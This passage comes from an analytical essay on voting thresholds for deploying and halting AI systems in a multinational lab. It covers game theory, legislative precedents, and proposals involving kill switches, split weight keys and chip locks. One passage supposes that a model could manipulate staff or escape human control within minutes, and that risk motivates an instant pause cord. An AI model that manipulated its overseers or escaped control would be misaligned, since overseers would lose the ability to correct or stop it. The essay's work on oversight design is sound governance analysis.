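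These results concern dividing money when everyone knows the odds and nobody can end up worse off than they started. They apply to a lab to the extent that five states can deploy a system early and keep most of the gains, for example by reserving its computing capacity for their own companies. Writing fixed shares into the treaty would remove that temptation without requiring unanimity, and would also reduce bargaining. The experiment is less informative about danger, because a player who refused $24 risked losing a modest sum, while a state voting on an untested system may be risking lives and will not know the odds.

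A veto also buys time to learn safely only before a deployment, because a vetoed halt leaves the system running while the lab investigates.

### Learning from a system that is already running

Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, models a group that can learn only by continuing. The group chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that is good for some members and bad for others. While the group uses the risky option, some members discover that they gain from it. The rest become more pessimistic the longer they go without success. The group can vote to stop at any moment, but then nobody learns anything more, so in this model it never has a reason to start again.

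A group under majority rule gives up on a risky option sooner than a lone decision-maker who values the information would, because its members may be unable to act on what they learn. In one of Strulovici's numerical examples, a person who cared only about immediate payoffs would give up once the chance of success fell to 10 per cent, while a person who also valued the information, and decided alone, would continue until it fell to 1 per cent. The group stops somewhere in between. A member that turns out to gain may see the others end the experiment, which Strulovici calls winner frustration. In the loser trap, a member that turns out to lose may have to live with the risky option for good because the winners have a majority.

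In an invented example, a lab with nine member states can run a free trial of a system. The trial immediately shows which states would gain 10 from keeping the system and which would lose 20. Beforehand, each state is equally likely to gain or lose. After the trial, the system stays on only if enough states vote to keep it. The example shows how the number of votes required affects whether a state should agree to the trial.

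| Votes needed to keep the system on | States needed to halt it | Expected value of the trial to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

If five votes are enough to keep the system on, every state should refuse the trial, even though it is free and would tell them what they want to know. Each state fears being one of as many as four losers whom the winners can outvote. The trial becomes worthwhile if three or four states are enough to halt the system. If any one state can halt it, the trial is worth almost nothing, because the winners would rarely be able to keep the system on.

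Strulovici proves that no fixed threshold is best in all cases. A threshold that changes over time can do better, and in the basic model the number of votes needed to continue should gradually rise. If the risky option is good for enough members, more and more of them should have found this out as time passes, so it is reasonable to demand more support. For a lab, this would mean making a system harder to halt at first and easier later. (Growing reliance on a system pulls the other way, since it makes halting more costly over time.)

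The basic model assumes that any news that arrives is good. A lab worried about accidents and misuse more closely fits a variant in which the system pays off steadily but occasionally causes a disaster for one member. Each month without a disaster makes the unharmed members more confident. If they are a majority, they may keep the system running even when the losses of the unlucky few exceed their own gains, so the group may stop too late as well as too early. The argument for making halts difficult at first does not apply to this variant, and Strulovici leaves open what happens when the damage is irreversible.

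Bowen and Anesi, in *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, find that even a small amount of redistribution among its members lets a committee experiment for the right length of time, provided that no member has a veto. If some members have one, the committee needs to be able to redistribute more. A lab that wanted to try a risky system could therefore promise in advance to share the gains with any state that turned out to lose.

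*Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) tested a simple model of this kind in a laboratory. In theory, the best rule barred votes during a trial, so that a majority could not abandon it too soon. But groups did better under simple majority rule, apparently because players' mistakes do less harm under it. This gives an AI lab some reason to keep its right to vote on a halt during a trial.

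### What the lab can still learn after a halt

Unlike the group in Strulovici's model, a lab can keep learning after it switches a system off, so a halt also has option value. Its staff can study records of past use, look for the cause of a fault and test repairs on isolated computers. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a fault is real and would do irreversible damage of 50 to each member within a month, while the system gives each member a benefit of 1 a month. Pausing for a month of tests gives up 1 per member and avoids an expected loss of 2.5. If the system is worth 60 to each member over its lifetime, the same suspicion would not justify scrapping it.

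While a system is withheld, the lab cannot learn how it behaves in ordinary use. If a fault appears once in a million uses and the lab can run 100,000 realistic tests, it has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Ten million real uses would almost certainly reveal it, but the people affected would bear the harm. The lab also cannot find out whether doctors come to rely on the system too much, whether criminals find new ways to misuse it, or whether the early benefits last.

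An unwanted halt therefore deprives a member of the knowledge it would have gained as well as the use of the system. In the earlier nine-member example, if the lost knowledge raised the cost of an unwanted halt from 20 to 40, the best halting threshold would rise from five votes to six. That increase makes sense only if the lab needs the system in full use to learn what it wants to know. If a few closely monitored hospitals can supply most of the same evidence, the members can require five votes to end general use and six to end the monitored trial as well.

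## What happens when the deployment and halting thresholds operate together?

A lab's member states will apply both thresholds to the same system, perhaps several times over its life. Even if each threshold looks sensible alone, together they can cause a system to be switched on and off repeatedly when no state has changed its position, or allow it to keep running after it has lost the support it needed to start.

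### Counting support in both directions

Suppose for now that each of the N members either wants the system running or does not, and votes accordingly. Let S be the number that want it running. If the system is off, they can start it, or restart it after a halt, when

S ≥ D.

If the system is on, the other N − S members can halt it when they have H votes, where H is the halting threshold. The system therefore keeps running only while

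S ≥ N + 1 − H,

which is the blocking number for a halt. The table applies both conditions to a lab of nine that requires six votes to deploy.

| States that want the system running | Three votes to halt | Four votes to halt | Five votes to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Off | Off | Off |
| 5 | Off | Off | Stays as it is |
| 6 | Can switch on and off repeatedly | On | On |
| 7 | On | On | On |

Suppose nine states vote and deployment takes six votes. If a halt takes four votes, the system runs only when at least six states currently want it to. If a halt takes five, a system with five supporters keeps running if it is already running and stays off if it is off, because five states cannot start it and the other four cannot stop it. If a halt takes only three, six states can start the system and the other three can halt it the next day.

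For such a cycle to occur, S must be at least D, so that supporters can start the system, and at most N − H, so that opponents can stop it. No value of S meets both conditions if

D + H > N.

When D + H is exactly N + 1, the outcome always follows current support. Each vote added to either threshold beyond that creates one more level of support at which the status quo stays in place. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) requires that if a group of members can change the status quo, the remaining members cannot change it back. This condition is more general because it also works when members have unequal votes.

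Six governments have little reason to deploy a system if they expect the other three to halt it the next day, so in practice they would look for a seventh vote. If deploying takes D of N votes and halting takes H, a lasting deployment needs D or N + 1 − H votes, whichever is larger. If the treaty requires six votes to deploy but lets any two states order a halt, a lasting deployment needs eight votes. If any one state can order a halt, it needs all nine, and the lab must again bargain under unanimity.

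Lawyers still disagree about whether the United States Supreme Court satisfies the condition. If five Justices can dismiss a case that four have taken up, the two thresholds add up to only nine. *The Rise and Fall of the Self-Regulatory Court* describes a general understanding that a dismissal needs five votes, including at least one from a Justice who voted to hear the case. Dorf (2013), writing in *The DIG Rule and the Rule of Four Reconsidered* just after the Court dismissed *Boyer v. Louisiana* by five votes to four, objects that one Justice's change of mind can then defeat four who still want to hear the case. He would always require six votes. According to *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025), however, any five Justices can dismiss any case at any time. The rule of four is itself only a custom, and Revesz and Karlan (1988), in *Nonmajority Rules and the Supreme Court*, found the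 Justices' own views of its scope remarkably inconsistent. A lab would do better to write into its treaty how many votes it takes to undo a halt.

### Seven votes to deploy and five to halt

In the earlier illustrative calculation, the best threshold was seven votes for deploying a system and five for halting it. The two thresholds add up to 12, so there is no danger of cycling, but a system with five or six supporters stays as it is, whether deployed or not.

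Suppose the lab deploys a system with seven votes, and two of those seven states later turn against it, leaving five in favor and four opposed. The system keeps running because four votes are too few to halt it, even though five would have been too few to deploy it. So although halting takes fewer votes than deploying, a system needs less support to keep running than to be deployed. To require the same seven supporters throughout, the treaty would have to let any three states halt the system.

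The same gap can keep a useful system off. If a false alarm reduces support from seven states to four, the other five can order a halt. Once an investigation has cleared the system, two states may support it again, but six supporters are not enough to restart it. If each state independently has a 70 per cent chance of wanting the system to run, support will fall in this gap, at five or six states, 44 per cent of the time.

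Some inertia is useful, since a lab that had to stop and restart a system whenever one government changed its mind would waste a lot of work. But states that abstain add to the inertia. In *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule points out that when a threshold is a share of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If two of the nine states abstain from a vote on halting, a system keeps running even when four states vote to halt it and only three vote to keep it. Abstaining also lets a government help defeat a halt without openly opposing it. Counting only the votes cast would avoid this, but three states could then halt a system by simple majority at a meeting that four of the nine had missed.

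States that look ahead may also vote against what they currently want. If the ranking of the nine states from most to least keen on the system never changes, thresholds of seven to deploy and five to halt mean that a deployment needs the consent of the seventh-keenest state and a halt needs the consent of the fifth. The seventh may want the system now but vote against deploying it because it expects the fifth to block a halt later, when the seventh would want one. The fifth may want a brief halt but vote against it because it expects the seventh to block the restart. If the thresholds were six and four, the sixth-keenest state would decide both questions, so it could vote for what it wanted at the time.

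Dziuda and Loeper show how large this effect can be. In one of their examples, three members whose preferences shift over time vote repeatedly on which of two policies to follow, here called "on" and "off". Switching on takes all three votes, while switching off takes two. If two votes were enough for either change, the policy would be "on" 69 per cent of the time. If the members voted for what they currently wanted, the stricter rule for switching on would reduce this to 55 per cent. But when they look ahead, the policy is "on" 99.96 per cent of the time, because its usual supporters hardly ever vote to switch it off when any one member could then keep it off permanently.

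The example uses figures that produce an extreme result, and its members cannot pay each other to change their votes. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that making a system hard to restart will keep it off more often. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2018) finds that this strategic voting increases when more consensus is required and when circumstances change faster. Circumstances in frontier AI change very quickly. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) similarly finds that groups may resist a beneficial change because of the further changes it would lead to.

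### Using the threat of a halt

The lab could remove the inertia by keeping seven votes for deployment and lowering the halting threshold to three, which brings the two thresholds' sum down to ten. Any three states could then demand concessions in return for leaving the system on.

When a deployment needs seven votes, three states can withhold theirs to win concessions. They lose that leverage once the system is running if a halt needs five votes. But if a halt needs only three, they can threaten one every year and ask for more computing capacity or a larger share of the revenue. Their leverage may grow as hospitals and power companies come to depend on the system.

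Suppose a system is worth 1 a week to each of the nine states and has 100 weeks of useful life left. If three states threaten to halt it indefinitely, the other six stand to lose 600 in total and might pay anything up to that to prevent the halt. The three would also lose 100 each, so the others may not believe the threat. It is easier to believe if the three have national systems that could do most of the same work.

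Even without threats, the lab has to keep seven states content instead of five. If each state independently has an 80 per cent chance of being content in a given year, at least five are content 98 per cent of the time and at least seven only 74 per cent. So in roughly one year in four, somebody would have to negotiate to keep the system running. The members would again face decision costs that they thought had ended with deployment, and users who expected this might keep their old equipment or avoid relying on the system at all.

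Finland's parliament had a comparable rule until 1992. Any 67 of its 200 members could postpone a bill that the majority had passed. According to Isaksson's *Party Behaviour in the Finnish Parliament* (1994), minorities used the rule to block only 110 of about 10,000 bills between 1917 and 1990. But Mattila's *From Qualified Majority to Simple Majority* (1997) explains that the indirect effects were more important. Governments had to negotiate every controversial bill with the opposition, and if the talks failed, they usually withdrew the bill or never introduced it.

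A bill was safe only with 134 supporters (200 + 1 − 67). Finland's cabinet from 1979 to 1982 had 133 seats, one too few. The Electoral Reform Society thinks the rule is part of why Finland still tends to form coalitions larger than a majority requires. A lab could likewise go for years without a single halt while a few states won concessions for not ordering one.

The Finnish minority could only delay laws that had not yet taken effect. Interrupting an AI system already in use would often do more damage, so the threat to halt it is stronger. It is also hard to predict who will use such a power. Mattila writes that the rule was meant to protect the constitution from a socialist takeover, but in the early 1990s left-wing parties used it to block welfare cuts.

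### What a minority should be able to do

Despite these dangers, there are good reasons to give a minority some power to act. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) examines rules that let fewer than half of a group's members change the status quo. For example, one-fifth of the members present in either house of the United States Congress can force a recorded vote, and many international organisations let a minority call an emergency session. Vermeule argues that such powers can benefit the whole institution because they make the majority justify its decisions in public. In a lab, five governments that wanted to ignore a worrying test result would at least have to explain why.

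An obvious objection is that the majority will simply reverse whatever the minority does. Vermeule replies that other rules and customs can protect the minority's decision, or the group can reserve these powers for decisions that are difficult to reverse, such as releasing information. A lab could therefore let two or three states require its staff to give all nine members the safety results for a system. Nobody can take that knowledge back, and the states that obtained it cannot demand a new concession each year for leaving it undisclosed. (Information that would help an attacker might have to stay within the lab.)

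A halt is much easier to reverse, so it needs protection from the majority. A decision that is hard to reverse is not necessarily suitable for a minority to make. For example, letting three states release a system for anyone to download would expose the other six to the unilateralist's curse.

Many of Vermeule's examples let a minority start a process but not decide its outcome, as Revesz and Karlan observe of the Supreme Court's rule of four. A lab could likewise let three states stop a system long enough to investigate it, then leave the decision to a larger number of states.

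The power to investigate an AI system may be of little use without the power to stop it in the meantime. Four Supreme Court Justices can agree to hear a condemned prisoner's case, but it takes five to postpone the execution. Under Chief Justice Rehnquist, another Justice would supply the fifth vote as a courtesy. *The Rise and Fall of the Self-Regulatory Court* reports that Justices have since sometimes withheld that vote, so a prisoner may be executed before the Court can consider the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* (2026) mentions a proposal to let four Justices postpone an execution, but Congress has not enacted it.

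A majority can also take away a minority's power by changing the procedure. A 1928 law lets seven members of the House oversight committee demand information from the executive branch. Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule* explains that the Republican majority adopted an order in 2023, and again in 2025, requiring the chair to be one of the seven. If the treaty gives any three of nine states the power to halt, it should require at least seven votes to amend that power, because the other six states could otherwise abolish it.

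### Halts that expire

If a halt ends automatically after two weeks, three states can interrupt the system but cannot keep it off indefinitely. States that usually support the system also have less reason to oppose a short check, since they will not need seven votes to restart it. Dziuda and Loeper recommend laws that expire automatically for much the same reason. Members are freer to respond to current circumstances when today's decision no longer determines what happens if tomorrow's vote fails. But the benefit depends on choosing a suitable default, and after a halt expires, the system runs by default.

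Letting a halt expire achieves little if the same three states can order a new one the next day. The table again uses the system with 100 weeks of useful life left, assuming that only three states want it off.

| Rule for a halt by three states | Longest time off | Loss to the other six states |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 100 weeks | 600 |
| Expires after two weeks, three votes to extend | 100 weeks | 600 |
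| Expires after two weeks, five votes to extend, new halts at any time | 100 weeks | 600 |
| Expires after two weeks, five votes to extend, one new halt a year | 4 weeks | 24 |

Only the last rule greatly reduces what the three can demand, because it combines an expiry date, a higher threshold for extensions and a limit on repeated use. The figures are for a system that restarts immediately after a halt. If engineers need another month to check it, even a short halt is expensive, and threatening one gives the three much of their leverage back.

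The threshold for extending a halt should not be too high either. If an extension needs X of N votes, the system comes back whenever at least N + 1 − X states want it back. With nine states and a threshold of five, it returns if five states support it. With a threshold of seven, it returns if only three do, even though the other six want it to stay off and deployment needed seven votes in the first place. A lab racing a competitor might accept this rule for a pause in training, but it would be strange for a deployed system suspected of causing harm. Ending a halt early should not be too easy. If six votes were enough, six supporters could immediately undo a halt imposed by the other three states, so an early restart should need at least seven.

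Two weeks may also be too short to find a fault. If the investigation needs five weeks and only four states are worried, the system will restart before the results are in. The members could make the first halt longer, but that would give any three states more leverage. Alternatively, they could let the lab's safety staff grant one extension while a specified test is still running.

A limit of one halt a year has a similar weakness, because a second danger may appear in the month after the first. Three states could not then order another halt, although five still could at any time. Allowing another halt whenever there is new evidence would lead to arguments over what counts as new. A simpler solution is to let each state support one of these short halts a year. Nine states could then order at most three a year, or six weeks in total, and any one group of three could stop the system for only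 two weeks.

That group might wait to call a halt until it would do the most damage, such as during the coldest week of winter for a system that runs a power grid. The lab could require the three to publish their evidence, which would make a purely commercial threat more embarrassing. But a government that looks hard enough can probably find some safety concern about any frontier system.

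## What thresholds have designers of joint AI projects proposed?

Forethought's design for a lab with nine founding states includes a full set of voting rules, most of them taken from Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies set up the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. Members would buy shares in the lab and vote in proportion to their holdings. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for all countries "in good standing", which broadly means those that do not train their own frontier models. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

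Under Forethought's proposal, most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could reach alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), which company builds the system, and whether to amend the treaty. Forethought favors a simple majority for everyday business because it is quick and because the United States might otherwise stay out. The higher threshold is meant to let the allies restrain American power on the decisions that matter most.

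### Who could deploy

Forethought gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. Its summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). Its draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Neither specifies whether this means two thirds of all equity or of the votes that countries actually hold, and the difference is large. The table shows the smallest coalitions that could deploy a system, assuming the eight smaller founders own equal shares and the reserved 10 per cent carries no votes.

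| Version | Who has bought equity | Two thirds of all equity | Two thirds of the votes countries hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Founders only | All nine founders | The United States alone |
| Draft treaty | Founders, and other countries with 23% | The United States and holders of 14.7% | The United States and holders of 8% |
| Summary | Founders only | All nine founders | The United States and five other founders |
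| Summary | Founders, and other countries with 23% | The United States, five other founders and holders of another 5.3% | The United States and five other founders |

Before anyone else buys in, the founders own 67 per cent of the equity, barely more than the two thirds needed to deploy. If all equity counts, each founder therefore has a veto. If only the votes that countries hold count, the United States has 52 of the 67, or 78 per cent, and can deploy by itself. It would lose that power if other countries bought more than 11 per cent of the equity, but not if companies did. Forethought is unlikely to want either result, since it hopes both to restrain the United States and to keep the project from getting bogged down.

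The second condition in the summary protects the smaller founders more than their votes do. Forethought's draft treaty omits it, so the United States and one large outside investor could deploy a system over the objections of all eight smaller founders. Under the summary's rule, any four founders could stop them. The United States has a veto in every version because everyone else together owns at most 48 per cent. It therefore expects no external cost from deployments, at least from those whose dangers it foresees, while the external cost to Japan or Canada depends on whether the treaty includes the second condition.

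### Who could halt

Forethought's list of major decisions does not include halting a system. If halting is an ordinary decision, the United States can halt any system alone, and the other eight founders cannot halt one without it, even with the support of every other shareholder. The smaller founders would therefore have some protection against a deployment but none once the system was running. For example, if Japan discovered that criminals were using the system to rob its banks, it would have to persuade the United States to halt it.

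One could also argue that deciding when to deploy a model includes deciding when to stop. A halt would then need two thirds of the vote, so the system would keep running if the United States objected, or if enough of the other members did. The earlier calculations give little reason to use the same threshold for deploying and halting. The lack of an explicit rule for halting is odd, because Forethought considers the ability to pause development for even a few months potentially very valuable, and gives it as a reason for having a single project.

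Members could also halt the project through its hardware. Forethought would place half the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. It proposes both measures to guard against the United States taking over the data centres once it has AGI. If each leader can use a switch alone, the threshold for halting is in practice one member, regardless of the treaty's voting rules.

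Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might well refuse such switches. It suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others have broken the agreement. If the eight smaller founders owned half the chips in equal parts, each could remove a sixteenth of the lab's computing power. That would slow the project but not stop a system that could run on the remaining chips. It would also make a mistaken halt much more expensive, since nobody can switch a destroyed chip back on.

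Forethought would also encrypt the weights and divide the key among the nine founders, so that decrypting them would take six founders. If the lab had to decrypt the weights again after every shutdown, four founders could keep a system off by withholding their parts of the key, but they could not use the key to stop a running system. With both kill switches and a divided key, one founder could halt a system and six would have to agree to restart it. A lasting deployment would therefore need the consent of all nine, which would require the bargaining that Forethought had hoped to avoid.

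The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided key, but it requires the lab to follow a responsible scaling policy, which the members would adopt by supermajority. The policy could list in advance the test results that trigger a halt, so that the members would not have to vote when a system produced them. They would then bargain before they knew which system would fail the tests or whose companies would depend on it.

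### Intelsat's answer to delay

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes an Intelsat voting rule that Forethought left out of its own proposal. The United States began in 1964 with about 60 per cent of the votes, and important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and satellite launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the European members could delay a launch for 60 days but could not prevent it if those three supported it.

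A threshold that falls over time gives a state less reason to demand too much for its vote, because the others may not need that vote after 60 days. This may be one reason why Intelsat's members took most of their decisions unanimously. An AI lab could copy the rule for deployments, though probably with a shorter deadline, because a rival could release several new models in 60 days. The rule would work badly for halts, because the threshold would be highest in the first days, when the members most need to act quickly, and lowest later, when a long halt has begun to seriously harm the system's users.

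Intelsat also ended the American veto when its permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the United States at 40 per cent of the votes. According to Forethought's survey of voting rules, the new board could decide substantive matters either with two thirds of the votes or with the support of all but three of its members. A country with 40 per cent could block a two-thirds vote alone, but it needed three allies to block a decision by the second route. Forethought's draft treaty is also temporary, and its members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

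### Pausing first and voting afterwards

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives halting much more attention. She assumes the United States government runs the project alone, so the voters are technical experts on a board rather than states. The board would use a simple majority for reversible, lower-risk decisions, such as adopting a new way of testing models. It would need a supermajority, whose size she does not specify, for more consequential and perhaps irreversible decisions, including using a new model inside the project and resuming training after a pause.

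No vote would be needed to start a pause. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by telling a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. Staff who stopped a run might have to justify the decision to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official a few hours later. The President could also order a halt alone.

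She reasons that an employee could use the cord to sabotage the project, but a model might escape human control within hours or even minutes, before a committee could meet. She considers letting staff only request a pause, but concludes that it is more cautious to let them order one and require senior approval for anything longer than an hour. This fits the earlier argument that longer halts should need more support. If the lab can restart quickly, a one-hour halt harms an unwilling member about 1/336 as much as a two-week halt would. In a joint lab, however, sabotage would be a bigger worry, because an employee might pull the cord on behalf of a government.

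Starting is much slower in her design. The staff must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board must agree. This happens before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use and whenever a model is to get access to more data or systems. If every vote had an 80 per cent chance of passing at the first attempt, independently of the others, a model would pass four votes in a row only 41 per cent of the time. The repeated votes reduce the risk of a hasty decision but increase decision costs.

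Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also let a small body act before the governments do. Their draft treaty would ban large training runs everywhere until superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, could be developed safely. It would not create a lab. A technical body could pause any training run it was monitoring if it saw worrying behaviour. In an emergency, its director could also tighten the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governments on an executive council approved it. Scher and colleagues say they chose this structure for speed.

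*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) would give one government the power to halt. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, could forbid a deployment or shut down the development of more advanced models by law. A single government can decide quickly, and the arrangement avoids the unilateralist's curse in its blocking form because only one state, rather than any of nine, can order a halt. But other governments would have to rely on the host's judgement. Bostrom also briefly suggests that a set number of parties, which he does not specify, could disable the hardware remotely by signing an order together.

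### Requiring everyone's consent

The executive council in Scher and colleagues' draft would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve in writing any training run large enough to need monitoring but too small to be banned. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without these two countries, and that having few decision-makers makes the agreement easier to adapt.

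The earlier formula supports the second argument. Leaving bargaining aside, a council of two should require both votes if an unwanted decision costs a member more than a blocked one. A council of five should require all five votes only if the unwanted decision costs more than four times as much, and a council of nine should require all nine only if it costs more than eight times as much. Consensus is therefore easy to defend between two states and becomes harder to defend with each state they admit. Scher and colleagues might well still require consensus, because they think the unwanted outcome could be human extinction and consider even a 10 per cent chance of that unacceptable.

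The draft is strict about starting training runs and can stop one quickly, but it cannot keep a run stopped if the government that most wants it to continue objects. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the wording makes no exception for pauses. A government could apparently veto a pause in its own training run, so a pause would last only as long as both states accepted it. The flat ban on the largest runs avoids this problem because it applies without anyone ordering a pause.

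In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare consensus with voting more directly. They discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that blocks computations that break an agreed set of rules. The chips accept new rules only if the right parties have signed them cryptographically. In the arrangement they mainly analyse, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign. The alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which any k votes out of n are enough, such as six of nine in the lab of nine.

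They favour requiring unanimous signatures to protect against abuse. Under a k-of-n rule, the other states could pass a rule that slowed down the kind of chip one rival mostly used, or threaten to until it shared its technology. They also see two drawbacks to unanimity: delay grows with the number of signatories, and the most risk-tolerant signatory can refuse every new restriction. A rule for chips usually forbids something, so voting on one is more like voting on a halt than on a deployment. Unanimity therefore protects states that want to carry on computing, but leaves everyone else exposed to the consequences.

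Aarne and Petrie write that under a k-of-n rule a state needs n − k votes to block a new rule, but the correct number is n − k + 1, which is four votes under a six-of-nine rule. They expect major states to insist on some kind of veto. But they think a state might accept a k-of-n rule if it were unsure enough whether it would be the one outvoted, which is essentially Buchanan and Tullock's argument about the constitutional stage.

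### When the members cannot agree

Each of these voting rules needs a default for when no proposal gets enough votes. Aarne and Petrie propose that each set of chip rules expire after a limited period, such as three months, and that the chips then lock unless they have received new rules. On its own, this would let any one signatory shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign new rules, and so demand concessions in return for signing. They therefore suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules.

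With nine signatories, any one could then block a new restriction, any five could extend the old rules, and any five could lock the chips by refusing to extend them. A halt of this kind could take up to three months, because the old rules would stay in force until they expired. If a single signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie also consider deliberately keeping the full veto, so that frontier development could continue only while every major state consented.

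In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the default after a pause is less clear. The longer a pause lasts, the more senior the approval it needs, which suggests that it ends if nobody extends it. But resuming also needs a supermajority of the board, which suggests that the pause continues by default. If a board of nine needs six votes to resume and only five members want to, training restarts under the first reading, but the other four can keep it stopped under the second. She probably intends the second reading, since she also requires a new safety case before training resumes.

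Finke's workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) deals entirely with how limits should end. He imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. Over five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which the parties would have to approve. If they could not agree on conditions, they could either agree to extend the limits for two more years or let them end. Finke prefers that the parties approve the conditions because an organisation deciding alone might be too lax for some and too strict for others.

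If 33 parties each had an independent 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 18 per cent of the time. Finke accepts that unanimity may not be achievable and suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. He would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. A right to leave limits what a state can lose by being outvoted, so states can more easily accept a lower threshold. But if extending the limits also requires unanimity, as Finke's wording suggests, any one party could make them expire by refusing to extend them.

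An older design, from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would give one international facility a monopoly on advanced AI. The facility would build more capable models only after proving that its existing ones were safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. This burden of proof makes halting the default, so supporters of a system cannot keep it going by prolonging the argument. But somebody still has to decide whether the proof is good enough, and if the member states decide by voting, they need a voting threshold for that decision too.

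### How the designers justify their numbers

Aarne and Petrie come closest to comparing external and decision costs. They weigh the abuse of power against delay and holding out, and they change the decision rule when the balance changes. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers costs, in the form of reversibility, urgency and the risk of sabotage, but does not put figures on them. Scher and colleagues cite the need for speed to justify quick action by the technical body, but they justify consensus on the council mainly by who holds power today.

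Forethought knew the argument about the two costs, since its survey of voting rules cites Posner and Sykes on it, but it says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that this research informed the proposal only indirectly. The main idea was to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the rest, which would make the project easier to agree on and less bureaucratic. That explains why some decisions need a supermajority. Forethought doesn't explain why it chose two thirds instead of three fifths or three quarters, or why it left out halts.

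If each of the nine founders had one vote and bargaining had no costs, six votes would be the best threshold for a deployment when an unwanted deployment harmed a member 1.25 to 2 times as much as a missed one. That ratio is plausible for a translation tool. It seems too low for releasing the weights of a powerful model, which nobody can undo, yet Forethought applies the same rule to both. Bargaining costs would narrow this gap, because when each extra vote also causes delay, the harm from an unwanted deployment must be larger to justify requiring six.

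The kill switches imply a very different ratio. If a halt only undid a deployment, letting any one of nine states order it would be best only if an unwanted system did at least eight times as much harm as the lack of a wanted one. Both rules can make sense if members use the switches only against a country trying to seize the data centres, since a seizure could harm the others far more than an ordinary deployment they had voted against. But a founder could also use the same switch to stop a system it merely disliked.

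## Can states be expected to agree on the thresholds the calculation recommends?

The calculation assumes that a state does not know which votes it will win, but some members of a joint AI lab would have a good idea when they signed the treaty. A country whose companies lead in AI can expect to gain more than most from fast deployment, so it would prefer a low deployment threshold. A country that hosts the data centres can cut their power whatever the treaty says, so it may want a high halting threshold that makes it hard for others to stop the system. A country that supplies the chips can delay the next training run by withholding them, but it cannot stop a running system that way, so it has more use for votes on a halt.

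### When a state can predict which rule favours it

Suppose seven votes would be the best deployment threshold for a member that did not know its position, but the leading state wants five. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that a member can often foresee some issues and find a rule that serves it better on those. But for such a rule to be adopted, they argue, the member's gain must also outweigh its losses on all the other decisions, and the other members must agree.

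Weighing those other losses is hard, because a rule that helps the leading state release its medical systems this year may help others release something it fears in five years. They argue that even a member free to dictate the constitution would have to be almost omniscient to be sure of gaining. Requiring unanimous agreement is a weaker safeguard in a lab, because eight states might well accept a rule that favours the ninth if the lab would be worth little without that state.

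Buchanan and Tullock's warning about predictable, lasting coalitions also applies here. They thought that a dominant group already in power would never give everyone else an equal part in government on economic grounds alone. But they cautioned against overemphasising this, because coalitions tend not to last if members can move between groups.

In the lab's case, the leading state might fall behind. Suppose it favours nine in ten proposed deployments while it leads, but only one in ten if it falls behind, because other countries' companies would then gain most. Suppose also that each of the other eight states is equally likely to vote yes or no, that the leading state minds a blocked deployment it wanted as much as an approved one it opposed, and that there are no bargaining costs.

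| Chance that the state keeps its lead | Deployment threshold it prefers | Chance of being on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 36% |
| 60% | 4 | 35% |
| 80% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 2 | 18% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

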